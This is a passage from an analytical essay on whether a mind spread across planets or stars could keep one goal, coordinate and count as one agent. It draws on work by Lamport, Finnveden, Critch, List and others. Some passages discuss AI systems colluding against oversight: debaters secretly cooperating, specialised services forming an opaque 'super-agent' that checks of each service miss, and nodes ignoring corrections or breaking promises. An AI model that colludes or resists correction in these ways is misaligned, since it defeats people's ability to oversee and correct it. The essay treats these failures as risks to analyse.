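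A longer delay may not be harder to handle. In *Delayed Voice Communication* (2013), Love and Reagan were surprised to find that talking with a 50-second delay was as difficult as with a 300-second one. One possible reason is that people still try to hold a conversation at 50 seconds, but at 300 they send the equivalent of letters. Love and Reagan also found that people lost track of the order of events and of which messages had reached the other side. Lamport's counters and explicit confirmations address these problems in computers. Teams did better when they sent longer messages less often, kept careful records of times and confirmed what they had received.

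Machines don't necessarily get frustrated, so the findings about mood may not apply to them. But a machine that sends instructions based on five-minute-old information has the same problem as a human controller who does so. The remedy, giving the distant crew more freedom to decide, is consistent with the earlier example in which a local node with a poor sensor outperformed a centre with old data.

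### When slower communication finds better answers

The studies of space crews treat delay as a handicap, which it is for urgent repairs. But slow communication can sometimes help a long search, because it stops everyone from adopting the same idea too soon.

David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) showed this with a simulation in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. A hundred simulated problem-solvers looked for the best setting of 20 switches. Each copied its neighbours' best setting if that was better than its own. Otherwise it flipped one of its own switches and kept the change if its score improved. On simple problems, where a series of small improvements always leads to the best setting, the fastest network did best. In complicated problems, many settings can't be improved by flipping a single switch, even though much better settings exist.

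When everyone could see everyone else, the group quickly copied an early success and got stuck on it. When information spread slowly, as in a line where each member saw only its immediate neighbours, different parts of the group kept working on different settings. These groups were behind at first but ended with a better answer. Groups with a moderate number of links did best when they had a moderate amount of time.

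A simple calculation shows how much diversity can matter. Suppose that 100 nodes each start with a random design idea, that one idea in 50 can become an outstanding design, and that early tests can't tell which. If all the nodes immediately settle on one idea, they have a 2% chance of picking an outstanding one. If they form ten clusters and each cluster settles on its own idea, the chance that at least one cluster picks an outstanding one is 18%. If every node develops its own idea, the chance is 87%, though each design then has only one node working on it. But if early tests do identify the best ideas, the nodes lose little by settling on the highest-scoring one.

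The philosopher Kevin Zollman found a similar effect in groups that learn from evidence. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), simulated scientists choose between an old method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be better. Each uses whichever method currently seems better, and learns from their own results and their neighbours'. If the new method is better but does badly at first by chance, a fully connected group may abandon it, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a ring, where each scientist hears from only two others, the bad results reach fewer people, so somebody is more likely to keep trying the new method. Zollman found that rings reached the right answer more often but took longer.

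*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) later found that the benefit of limiting communication appears only when the problem is hard to learn, for example when the groups are small, each experiment yields little data and the two methods are almost equally good. With plenty of evidence, more communication did not make the groups less reliable. A superintelligence could collect a great deal of evidence on many questions, so Zollman's effect may matter to it only for questions at the limits of what it can measure.

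An experiment with people contradicted the simulations. For *Collaborative Learning in Networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 games on the Web in which groups of 16 people searched a map for oil. Everyone had three neighbours, but information spread across the group faster in some networks than in others. The map had one high peak among many lower ones, which should have favoured the slower networks. Groups that shared information did better than people who searched alone, and the groups with the faster networks did best.

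Mason and Watts trace the difference to how people choose between copying and exploring. Simulated agents automatically copy any neighbour who has done better, whereas people sometimes keep exploring, so news that spreads fast doesn't necessarily make them all alike. The games also lasted only 15 rounds, and the faster network was ahead at the start in Lazer and Friedman's simulation too, so the experiment doesn't refute their result for long searches. It does show that the result depends on how members use the news they receive.

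*How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer, 2018) describes another experiment with people, which varied how often they communicated. Groups of three tried to find the shortest route through a set of points, and saw one another's answers after every round, only occasionally, or never. Groups in constant contact had better average answers than groups with no contact, but found the best route less often. Groups with occasional contact did well on both measures. Planets that train one model in rounds, or regions of a swarm that exchange designs when their orbits bring them close, would similarly alternate between working separately and sharing results.

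Tests on language models have so far measured computation used more than performance on long searches. In *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology* (2024), a group led by Yunxuan Li let some agents read only a few of the others' answers during a debate. These agents matched or exceeded the accuracy of agents that read everything, with much less computation. Such debates last only a few rounds, so they don't show whether sparse links would protect good ideas over weeks of work. That protection could matter, since Understanding AI names groupthink as a possible weakness of agent swarms.

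The results of the experiments and simulations are consistent if the best pattern of communication depends on the task. When each step needs the result of the one before, as in the Minecraft task, splitting the work hurts performance however the group communicates. When the work can be divided, fast sharing helps if early results predict final ones well or if time is short. Slower sharing helps if early results are misleading and there is time to recover from a slow start.

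### What carries over to a superintelligence

Most of these studies changed who could talk to whom or how much effort a message took, and kept message travel time close to zero. Only the space studies imposed a real delay, of at most five minutes, and they used small crews. A number such as the 81% gain in financial analysis is therefore not a forecast for a mind spread between planets.

The cost of extra tokens may matter less in future. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, so about a year of progress would offset the nearly fourfold token use of Anthropic's teams. Communication delay doesn't become less of a problem in this way, because faster nodes have to wait more steps for the same message.

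Dividing sequential work should also harm a superintelligence's performance, because even a superintelligent node can't use a result that doesn't exist yet. It may find a method with fewer sequential steps, but the remaining steps still have to be done in order. The failures of delegation seem more temporary, since they arose from vague instructions and models with little training in teamwork.

Sparse links keep ideas diverse only if the nodes have different ideas to begin with. Copies of one model with the same data might all develop the same design on different planets, so they would need random variation or different starting points. The rule nodes follow for copying one another's ideas also matters. A mind with fast links could get the benefit of slow ones by having some nodes ignore the others' results for a month, but a mind with slow links could not speed them up for an urgent problem.

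An experiment could separate the effect of delay from the other influences fairly easily. Researchers could give the same agents the same task and the same number of messages, and delay each message by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 steps of work. They could do this both for tasks that divide well and for tasks that don't, and compare the results. They would also need to let the agents reorganise for each delay, because the crews in the mock spacecraft coped much better once they had methods that suited the delay.

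## Keeping one purpose across long distances

The groups in most of those experiments had one task and kept it for a few hours or days. A mind spread between stars would have to keep its goal for thousands of years, and many of its parts couldn't get a reply from one another within a human lifetime. Some astronomers argue that no civilisation could stay united under those conditions.

### The argument from distance

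Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, make the case for looking for the waste heat of alien technology in other galaxies. They had to deal with a popular explanation for why nobody has seen any aliens, which is that advanced species lose interest in space travel. They reply that this would have to be true of every culture of every species at all times, and they call the mistake the "monocultural fallacy". They expect a widespread species to have many cultures because of distance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

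1. Cultures change, and separate groups change in different ways.
2. Groups remain one culture only if they exchange messages and people, or somebody can force them to conform, faster than they change.
3. Between stars, even light takes longer than that.
4. Colonies round different stars therefore can't keep one culture or one purpose.

Their main analogy is with the European empires. News and settlers crossed the oceans slowly, so the colonies developed their own cultures, and the home country could control some of them only by sending troops at great expense. An interstellar Napoleon, they write, couldn't hope to control colonies more than one "light-lifetime" away, meaning the distance light travels in one lifetime. They instead expect a *supercivilisation*, a large set of separate civilisations that share features because of their common origin, not because they coordinate. Only faster-than-light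 signals would avoid this.

The argument applies once the delay is a substantial part of a lifetime, or much longer than a culture takes to change. The delay between Earth and Mars is far too short for the argument to apply to people. But delays seem longer to fast minds, as Cannell pointed out, and at a million times human speed, news from Mars could take 42 subjective years to arrive. If the goals of such minds changed as much per thought as human goals do, the argument would apply even within one solar system.

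The last step is the weakest. The first three steps show at most that distant colonies can't coordinate, but a supercivilisation can still have features that come from its common origin. A purpose could be one of them if the colonies all set out with it and none lost it.

### Copying a goal exactly

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, challenge the first step for minds that run on computers. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the general abilities of a person, would make it technically possible to preserve detailed specifications of values perfectly. Institutions built on AGI could then, with high probability, pursue those values competently for millions and plausibly trillions of years, which is called *lock-in*. A computer can copy a digital mind bit for bit, repair copying errors and compare later versions with a stored original,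 none of which people can do with their children or their colonies.

Repairing errors in a stored goal is the easy part of keeping one purpose. Suppose a node stores its goal in a one-gigabyte file, and each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any year. A single copy would pick up about 8,000 wrong bits a year. If the node keeps several copies and resets every bit to the majority value once a year, an error lasts only if most copies of the same bit flip in the same year.

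| Copies | Chance of a lasting error in one year | In a million years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 2.4% | practically certain |
| 5 | 8 in 100 million | 8% |
| 7 | 3 in 10 trillion | 3 in 10 million |
| 9 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a trillion |

With nine copies, the chance of a lasting error in a trillion years is about one in a million. Distance makes no difference, because the node can store all nine copies locally. The calculation assumes the errors are independent, but a fault in the program that makes the copies could damage them all at once.

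Distant nodes can also compare their files by sending very little data. A program can calculate a 256-bit *fingerprint* from each file, and different files will almost certainly have different fingerprints. Even Voyager 1's link could send a fingerprint in under two seconds, plus the travel time. However, a match shows only that the other node had the right file when it sent the message, not that it was following the file.

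Error correction also protects only against accidental changes. A node that decides to change its goal can change all nine copies. It has a reason not to, since a later version with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. But this reason can't prevent a change too gradual for the node to notice.

### Minds that learn

A mind that learns has to change, and the question is whether its goal can stay the same while the rest of it changes. This would be simple if the goal were in a file that the rest of the mind could read but never alter. In today's language models, however, skills and whatever goals they have depend on the same parameters, so training that improves a skill can also change what the model tries to do. A designer could forbid further training, but a node sent to another star could then never improve on the abilities it had when it left. Averaging parameters might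 keep nearby copies similar, but copies at different stars would grow too different for averaging to work.

The node could instead test every new version of itself before switching to it, by giving it a long list of decisions and comparing its answers with those of an earlier version. Which earlier version it uses matters a lot. If each version disagreed with the one before on a random 0.1% of the decisions, which looks harmless, then after 1,000 versions the latest would disagree with the original on about 63% of them. Comparing each version with the stored original would reveal this, but some of the disagreements would be improvements due to new knowledge, and the node would have to decide which.

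Even an unaltered goal needs interpreting when the concepts in it change. Suppose two nodes have the goal of preserving every living species, and one learns to rebuild any animal from a digital record of its genes. It concludes that a species on record is preserved, and builds computers on the animals' land. The other node thinks a record isn't a living species and regards this as a catastrophe. Both nodes still store exactly the same goal, but it doesn't settle the dispute because their builders never had to consider the question. Each node could sincerely accuse the other of betraying the original purpose, though neither has been disloyal. The many-bodied ruler in Ann Leckie's novels comes into conflict with herself in a similar way.

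Each node could carry a frozen copy of the original mind and ask it to rule on such cases. Because the copies are identical programs, they would give the same answer to the same question. But the nodes may describe the case differently, and a copy can't judge an unfamiliar concept without learning about it, which changes the copy. The nodes could reset their copies after every ruling, but each copy would then have to relearn everything for the next case and wouldn't remember how it had ruled before.

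So the case for lock-in is very strong for the text of a goal but considerably weaker for its meaning. Finnveden and his co-authors also claim only that lasting lock-in would be feasible. Most minds could still drift because nobody bothered to prevent it.

### Loyalty without a garrison

The second step of the argument assumes that unity requires exchange or force. The European powers needed troops because their colonists had interests of their own. Copies that share a goal and a policy have nothing to fight over, and they can coordinate on many things by working out the same plan separately. The step is therefore doubtful for copies that stay alike, but it becomes relevant again once they start to differ.

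Exchange between stars would also be faster for digital minds than for people. At Voyager 2's speed, a ship would take 75,000 years to reach the nearest star. Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, points out that a mind that can move between computers could travel as a signal, and that the trip would take no time for the traveller. He estimates that a human brain stores about 7 × 10¹⁴ bits, which a link of one gigabit a second could send in about eight days. Migrants could then arrive as quickly as news, so the slow exchange of people, one reason overseas colonies grew apart, would be less of a problem. The centre could also send an inspector instead of written orders. The inspector could examine the colony's current state and respond on the spot, but only if the colony agreed to run the inspector on its computers.

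Written corrections might help even though they would arrive years late. Suppose a node's goal drifts at random, typically by one unit in the first year. Random steps partly cancel, so after t years the goal is typically √t units from where it started, or 100 units after 10,000 years. Suppose also that the node reports constantly to a centre whose own goal stays fixed. The centre sends back corrections that take into account those already on their way. Each correction removes the drift up to the time of the report, leaving only the drift that built up during the signals' round trip. That is about 3 units for a node at the nearest star and 14 for a node 100 light-years away.

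Late corrections therefore limit slow, random drift quite well, as long as the node accepts them. But a node whose goal has drifted far enough may prefer its new goal and ignore the centre's corrections. Nothing would then limit how far the two goals diverge.

The third step compares the delay with the speed of change, and Hippke notes that digital minds could adjust the clock speed of their computers. A mind that ran at a thousandth of human speed would experience the 8.4-year round trip to the nearest star as about three days. If change depends on how much a mind thinks, it would change very little while it waited for a reply. It would still need guards that ran quickly if it had faster rivals.

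### Would close minds merge?

In the same paper, Hippke also considers the opposite case. He conjectures that purely digital minds might tend to become one entity if messages between them take very little time. As they exchanged thoughts, their beliefs and cultures would mix, until an outside observer saw a single "group mind" that pursued aligned objectives without destructive competition or war. He adds that it might then no longer be useful to ask whether it is one mind or many.

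The conjecture that minds exchanging thoughts would merge their goals appears in a footnote, without a model or data to support it. Minds can share knowledge without sharing goals, as opposing chess players do, so exchanging thoughts might not be enough. Merging also requires differences to disappear faster than new ones arise, and specialised work keeps creating new ones. The conjecture is more plausible for copies that start with the same goal and can read one another's memories directly.

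If Hippke and Wright's group are both right, a large population of minds would end up divided into regions, each with its own purpose. Each region would be small enough for signals to cross it quickly compared with the pace of change, so the regions would shrink as the minds got faster.

### A singleton between the stars

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a world government on Earth wouldn't be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach.

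A singleton can contain many different agents with goals of their own, as a liberal democracy does, and doesn't have to be a dictator. All singletons can solve coordination problems that affect everybody, such as arms races or a race to colonise space that wastes the resources there.

Light delay makes some kinds of singleton impractical. Suppose a node 10 light-years from the centre begins to arm itself. The centre finds out 10 years later. A fleet then needs another 100 years to get there at a tenth of the speed of light, which Hippke gives as roughly the limit for ships that carry their own fuel and don't use antimatter. If the rebels double their forces every five years, those forces will be four million times their original size when the fleet arrives. A singleton of this size therefore needs enough loyal agents at every site from the beginning, and they have to stay loyal, because it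 can't rely on a central army.

Two of the forms on Bostrom's list don't need a centre. In one, all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to share fundamentally the same values, and he is willing to count those values and everyone who holds them as an "agency". In the other, agents follow a moral code that requires them to favour others who follow it. Once enough agents follow the code and can check on one another, the rest benefit from joining. Neighbours can do the checking, so enforcement doesn't have to wait for a signal from far away.

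It is less clear whether such a code could control a domain light-years across. It can settle only the cases its writers foresaw or those that follow from its principles. For example, it might give every unclaimed planet to the nearest node. But stars move relative to one another, and Wright and colleagues estimate that each star gets new neighbours roughly every 100,000 years, so the node that is nearest now may not be nearest when a ship arrives. The code would need a rule for that too. Where it has no rule, nodes would have to decide for themselves and might come into conflict.

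Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, based partly on the historical trend from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international organisations. But that trend occurred on one planet while communication was getting faster, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a civilisation spreads out and communication slows again. If the founders want a singleton, they should arrange it before the first independent colony leaves.

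They may also have good reasons not to want one. If one state goes wrong, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or set it an example. Bostrom points out that nobody can do this for a bad singleton. Finnveden and his co-authors think a wide variety of values could be locked in, which presumably includes terrible ones. Disunity protects the species as a whole. Wright's group argue that a supercivilisation is very unlikely to die out, because its members are too independent for one collapse to spread to all of them.

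### When the parts already differ

So far the parts have started with one goal. But two nations might build a joint system, or two branches of a mind might meet again after centuries apart, with different goals and beliefs. They would presumably want a *Pareto-optimal* policy, meaning one that can't be improved for one party without making it worse for the other.

If the parties have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi tells them what such a policy looks like. It gives each party's goals a fixed weight and maximises the weighted total. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that this fails when their beliefs differ. The joint policy then has to judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and it has to change the weights over time. At each point, it multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability that this party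 had given to everything the system has observed so far:

new weight of A : new weight of B = w_A × P_A : w_B × P_B

Suppose nodes A and B own an energy collector together and start with equal weights. A thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the collector will meet a dust cloud, and B thinks the probability is 0.2. When the collector meets the cloud, the weights change from 1:1 to 0.8:0.2, or 4:1 in favour of A. If there had been no cloud, they would have become 4:1 in favour of B.

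This is the same calculation as updating beliefs on evidence, but here it changes how much each node's *goals* count. B would agree to this beforehand because it expects to be right, even though losing influence for being wrong about some dust seems unfair. Suppose that each node values all the energy at 30, half of it at 20 and none at 0. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, giving everything to A scores 24, sharing equally scores 20 and giving everything to B scores 6, so A gets it all. Before the observation, each node thinks it has an 80% chance of getting all the energy, an expected value of 24. An equal split is worth only 20 to each, so both prefer what is in effect a bet.

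These values come from Critch's example, in which Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each expects 27. With fixed weights the robot can't do this, because the colour has no effect on how much either of them enjoys cake. It will either share the cake or favour the same person, whatever the colour. Even if the weights leave it indifferent between two divisions, it can't give both people an expected 27.

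A small disagreement doesn't necessarily lead to a bet. If A and B had given the cloud probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, betting would be worth 18 to each, less than they would get by sharing. But small differences add up over many observations. Suppose that A gives a certain kind of event a probability of 0.6 each time, B gives it 0.5, and it happens 60% of the time. After 100 observations, the weights are about 7.5 to 1 in favour of A. After 1,000, they are more than 500 million to 1. Over the lifetime of a distributed mind, such a policy would end up serving almost entirely the goals of whichever party predicted best, even though predicting well doesn't make a party's goals better.

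Parts with different beliefs can't expect an efficient compromise between their goals to stay the same. If they want it to, they should pool their evidence before they separate, until they assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe. The ratio of the weights on their goals then never changes.

Distance makes some of the theorem's conditions hard to meet. The theorem assumes one machine that remembers everything, and parties who know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If two sites made different observations, they would calculate different weights until they exchanged records. Critch also points out that parties may lie about their beliefs and goals to get a better deal, and that the theorem doesn't determine which starting weights are fair. A policy that ignores one party completely can still be Pareto-optimal.

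### A promise made before separation

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, apply the same result to contracts and treaties, and suggest that making the hidden bets explicit could help negotiations succeed. They add that the parties must still be willing to keep the contract after its bets are settled.

Node B promised to give up the energy if there was a cloud. Now that the cloud has appeared, keeping the promise leaves B with nothing, whereas an equal split would have given it 20. If B controls the machines at its end and A is ten light-years away, B can keep some of the energy, and A won't find out for ten years. The larger the bet, the more both sides expect to gain from the promise, and the more the loser gains by breaking it.

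The nodes can allow for this by making a smaller bet. Suppose the collector delivers energy regularly, and a node that breaks away can get energy worth 10 per delivery for itself. The agreement could give the loser half of every second delivery, which is also worth 10 per delivery on average, so the loser would gain nothing by leaving. The winner would then average 25. Before the observation, each node expects 0.8 × 25 + 0.2 × 10 = 22. This is less than the 24 it would expect if both were sure to keep their promise, but more than the 20 from sharing equally.

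An updateless agent would keep even the larger promise, because it judges a policy from the point of view it had before the observation. But centuries may pass between a node making the promise and having to keep it, and its goals or its way of deciding may have changed by then. The nodes could instead put the collector under the control of a machine that follows the agreed policy and that neither can reprogram, like the robot with the cake. That machine would need the backup copies and the stored original more than either node does.

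## When many parts count as one agent

If two nodes let a machine run their energy collector under an agreed policy, the collector may act in ways that neither node would have chosen alone. The nodes and the machine might then be three separate agents or one larger agent. A *collective agent* is a group whose joint behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as one agent with its own goals, whether or not the group has experiences.

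### A group with its own judgments

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) describes an agent as having states that represent how things are (beliefs), states that represent how it would like them to be (goals), and the ability to act on its surroundings in line with both. A firm can meet these conditions, but people who merely act together may not. List regards each striking worker as an agent, for example, but not the group of strikers, even if they share an intention.

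A group can't always form its beliefs by counting votes. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) shows this with a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

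Each judge is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict each other, a problem called the *discursive dilemma*. In another example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different claim, so each claim has majority support, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

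List and Pettit proved that other voting rules have the same problem. Suppose a rule accepts every combination of consistent individual views and treats all members alike and all propositions alike. For some combinations, it will produce group judgments that leave a question unanswered, contradict each other or omit something that follows from them.

A group therefore has to give something up. The court could vote only on the contract and the breach and deduce the verdict, or let one judge decide. The members could also discuss the case until their views are similar enough for majority voting to work. Or the group could require a very large majority. If it votes on k linked propositions and adopts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of the members accept, fewer than 1/k of the members reject each adopted proposition. At least one member must then accept all of them, so they can't conflict.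 But with a hundred propositions the threshold is 99%, so the group may leave most questions open.

A group that keeps its judgments consistent may therefore hold judgments that few or none of its members share. List uses this to help argue that a group's agency is more than the agency of its members. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports that an empirical test of the dilemma found no such gap between the attitudes of groups and members, and concludes that the dilemma is a lesson about designing institutions. Members may also vote strategically. If the court deduces its verdict, Judge 1 can free the defendant by falsely denying that there was a contract. Nodes with a shared goal would have less reason to do this.

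The dilemma can also arise over time. List and Pettit describe a party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, and must decide in September whether to cut other spending. Its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently decide then.

If the court's earlier rulings bind its later ones, the order of its decisions can change the verdict. If it votes on the contract and then the breach, it has to find the defendant liable. If it votes on liability first and then the contract, it has to deny the breach, although two judges believe there was one. Earth and Mars could therefore count the same votes in different orders and reach opposite verdicts. To reach the same judgments, they need to agree on one order of decisions, which Lamport's logical clocks can supply.

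### One decision-maker in place of many

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, test a group's behaviour instead of looking for its beliefs. They start with a detailed causal model of what each member responds to and how the members' choices affect the outcome. They then look for a simpler model that replaces several members with one decision-maker, who chooses the best action for some goal. The group counts as a collective agent with that goal if the simpler model predicts the same outcomes as the detailed one, both when nobody interferes and when somebody changes part of the system, such as the rewards.

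The main example is an *actor–critic* system, a common design in machine learning. The actor chooses an action, which affects the state of the world and therefore the reward. The critic predicts the reward for each action. The actor tries to get the highest prediction, and the critic tries to predict accurately, so neither aims at the reward itself.

Suppose action A leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action B with probability 0.7, and otherwise the result is state 0. The chance of a reward is 0.9 in state 1 and 0.1 in state 0. An accurate critic predicts a reward with probability 0.26 for A and 0.66 for B, so the actor chooses B. If an engineer swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to A. A model without a critic, in which a single agent seeks the reward, predicts both choices. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that such a model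 predicts the actor's choices for any probabilities in their one-step version.

The proof assumes that the critic has already adjusted. If the critic is ten light-minutes from the actor, the actor will keep choosing B for at least 20 minutes after the swap, and the one-agent model will be wrong during that time. Jørgensen and colleagues note that their models describe settled behaviour and don't naturally cover the learning that leads to it.

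Agents that share a goal can still fail the test, because the result also depends on how they reason. In another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gains 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. A single agent would always choose 1 for both. Two agents that each respond as well as possible to the other's choice can get stuck at 0, like the two sites that both trusted their own readings in the earlier team problem. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair counts as one agent.

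Without a further condition, everything would be an agent, because even a rock's behaviour is optimal for a goal that values all outcomes equally. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if some change elsewhere in the system would change its rule for acting. A simple thermostat fails this test. It reacts to the temperature, but if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold.

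One proof shows that members with fixed rules can't together form a non-trivial agent, provided that a simpler model of the group keeps apart the different things the group observes and that every change in the model corresponds to a possible change in the real group. Under those conditions, a swarm whose nodes could never revise their rules would not count as a non-trivial agent, however orderly it looked.

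Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well the one-agent description fits groups that vote. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and its citizens benefit from its pollution up to a point but suffer from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and trained a model to predict the new pollution levels as if each country were one agent. They compared its errors with those of a forecast that pollution would stay the same.

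| Voting rule | Error of one-agent model | Error of "no change" forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule uses payments to make honesty worthwhile, then picks the level with the greatest total benefit to the country's citizens. The model was bound to suit this rule, because that total has exactly the mathematical form the model assumes for a country. The median vote is better evidence, since nothing guaranteed a good fit. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides, so the country doesn't behave like one predictable agent even though each citizen has consistent preferences. The simulation illustrates the method and was not meant to be realistic.

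### How far a self extends

A third approach comes from biology. In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"*, Levin (2019) defines the boundary of a self by the most distant events, in space and time, that a system can measure and tries to regulate. He uses "goal" as engineers do, to mean a state that a feedback system works towards. A tick's goals concern its immediate surroundings, while a person may work towards something decades away or on the other side of the planet. Selves can also overlap, so a cell, an organ and the animal containing them can each have its own boundary.

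Levin's examples include groups of cells with goals much larger than any single cell. When experimenters disturb the positions of a tadpole's facial organs, the eyes and jaws move along unusual paths until they form a largely normal frog face. When they disturb the signals that distinguish left from right in an embryo, all the cells in a region take on the same random identity, instead of each taking on its own.

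Levin thinks cancer shrinks the self. In his view, a cell that loses electrical contact with its neighbours stops helping to maintain a body that lasts decades and pursues its own growth, treating the rest of the body as its environment. Researchers made healthy pigment cells in genetically normal tadpoles behave like spreading cancer just by changing the voltage of certain cells. The opposite change stopped human cancer genes from causing tumours. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, which later developed the idea, describes the channels between cells as a regulated fusion that lets them share physiological information. The experiments support the claim that communication between cells affects which goals they serve, but a biologist could accept this without calling a group of cells a self.

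If a region of a swarm lost contact with the others, it might start to treat them as a source of materials. But it could also store a goal that concerns the whole swarm and keep working towards it using predictions.

### One swarm on several timescales

Consider a swarm spread evenly over a sphere at the Earth's distance from the Sun, like Sandberg's Uranos. If something happens at one node, the largest share of the swarm that can know about it after t seconds is

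(ct / 2R)²

where R is the sphere's radius and c is the speed of light.

| Time since the event | Largest share of nodes that can know |
| --- | --- |
| 1 second | 0.0001% |
| 1 minute | 0.4% |
| 10 minutes | 36% |
| 16 minutes 40 seconds | 100% |

If the swarm votes on energy budgets every 3.7 hours, as in the earlier timetable, keeps its decisions consistent and follows them, then on List and Pettit's account it can be an agent in energy matters, with a group belief about the star's output, a goal for using it and the means to act. But if a piece of debris will hit a collector in one second, only the local controller can form a judgment about it in time.

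The causal test gives a similar result. If the star dims, the nodes adjust over several hours, and a model with a single planner may predict the new pattern of energy use well. If the planner in that model learns of events instantly, the model would fail in the first second after debris appears, because almost no distant node could respond. On Levin's account, the swarm's boundary may take in the whole orbit and centuries of planning, yet the swarm can't regulate a collision that is over before news of it reaches most nodes. The local controller's boundary is much smaller but includes the collision. Levin suggests measuring an agent's maximum cognitive rate by how fast information crosses its body, which would show this limit.

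The swarm can therefore be one agent for slow decisions and many agents for fast ones. This is an inference, since none of the three accounts was written about such a swarm. However, the whole swarm may have chosen the rule by which controllers avoid debris, in which case a model of one agent that chooses rules, instead of individual moves, might predict the fast responses too. Suppose dodging to the left starts to endanger neighbours. If each controller changes its own rule within seconds, the controllers are separate agents in this matter. If they all keep the old rule until the next joint vote replaces it, the swarm is the agent that chooses the rule, and the controllers only apply it.

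### Larger agents that nobody designed

A collective agent may also form by accident. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that several simple AI systems could become a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has alone. Drexler thought specialised AI services could be safer than a single superintelligence, but Jørgensen and colleagues point out that this depends on preventing the services from forming such an agent.

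The actor–critic system shows how an inspector could miss an agent made of several parts. Under a standard method for finding incentives, neither the actor nor the critic appears to have a reason to manipulate the state of the world. Together they do have a reason, because the state determines the reward. Checking each service's goal separately could therefore give false reassurance.

The opposite problem arises in safety methods that need AI systems to remain rivals. In *debate*, two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. If they secretly cooperate, they become one agent with some other aim. Jørgensen and colleagues hope that results like their theorem about fixed rules could help rule out such cooperation, but debaters that adapt to each other don't meet that theorem's conditions.

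Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, describes a similar danger on a planetary scale. She argues that increasingly capable AI systems will connect people, cloud platforms and everyday devices into one or more "global brains" that process information, develop goals and act like agents. She warns that services owned by different companies may organise themselves into larger, opaque systems that the usual methods of aligning AI with human values don't cover, and calls this the "AI Megasystem Control Problem".

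Schneider thought in early 2025 that a global brain might already exist or was likely within five to ten years, but she admits that hidden capacities would make one hard to recognise. Connection alone is weak evidence of a global brain, since the two million agents on MoltBook were connected but mostly ignored one another. An investigator could look for stronger evidence by changing what one service is rewarded for and checking whether the others adjust to keep the overall result the same. This test would require access to systems that rival companies own. Communication delays would do little to prevent such an agent from forming on Earth.

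### Whether successful prediction is enough

According to List, successfully predicting something's behaviour by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it is one, but doesn't make it one. To *be* an agent, it must actually have beliefs and goals and act on them. Jørgensen and colleagues grant that goal-directed behaviour may not be all there is to agency. They mention flowers and their pollinating insects as a group that people might intuitively regard as one agent. We might predict what the insects and flowers do together by assigning them a single goal, but it's hard to say where the pair would hold a belief.

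Prediction also has a practical weakness because the same behaviour often fits several goals. An observer may correctly conclude that a group is an agent and still be wrong about what it will do in a new situation. The voting model, for instance, was tested only on changes of the same kind as those it had learned from.

For safety, the weaker test may still be more useful. A group that reliably steers towards a harmful result is dangerous whether or not it has real beliefs, and investigators can study its behaviour without first settling what a belief is. Stronger conditions matter more for deciding who is responsible. List gives the example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company that ran the ferry, but the courts held nobody adequately responsible. List argues that treating the company itself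 as responsible might have corrected this.

A distributed mind could likewise make a harmful joint decision that every node opposed, like the sacrifice that all three employees rejected. Replacing one node might then change nothing, and preventing a repeat would require changing how the nodes combine their judgments.

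## Whether a spread-out system could be one conscious mind

A swarm could pass every test of collective agency without being a conscious subject. A conscious subject has experiences, so there is something it is like to be that subject. The company that ran the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* could sign contracts, set policies and perhaps deserve blame, but few people think it felt anything when the ferry sank. A swarm's nodes might also each have experiences without any single subject having them all together.

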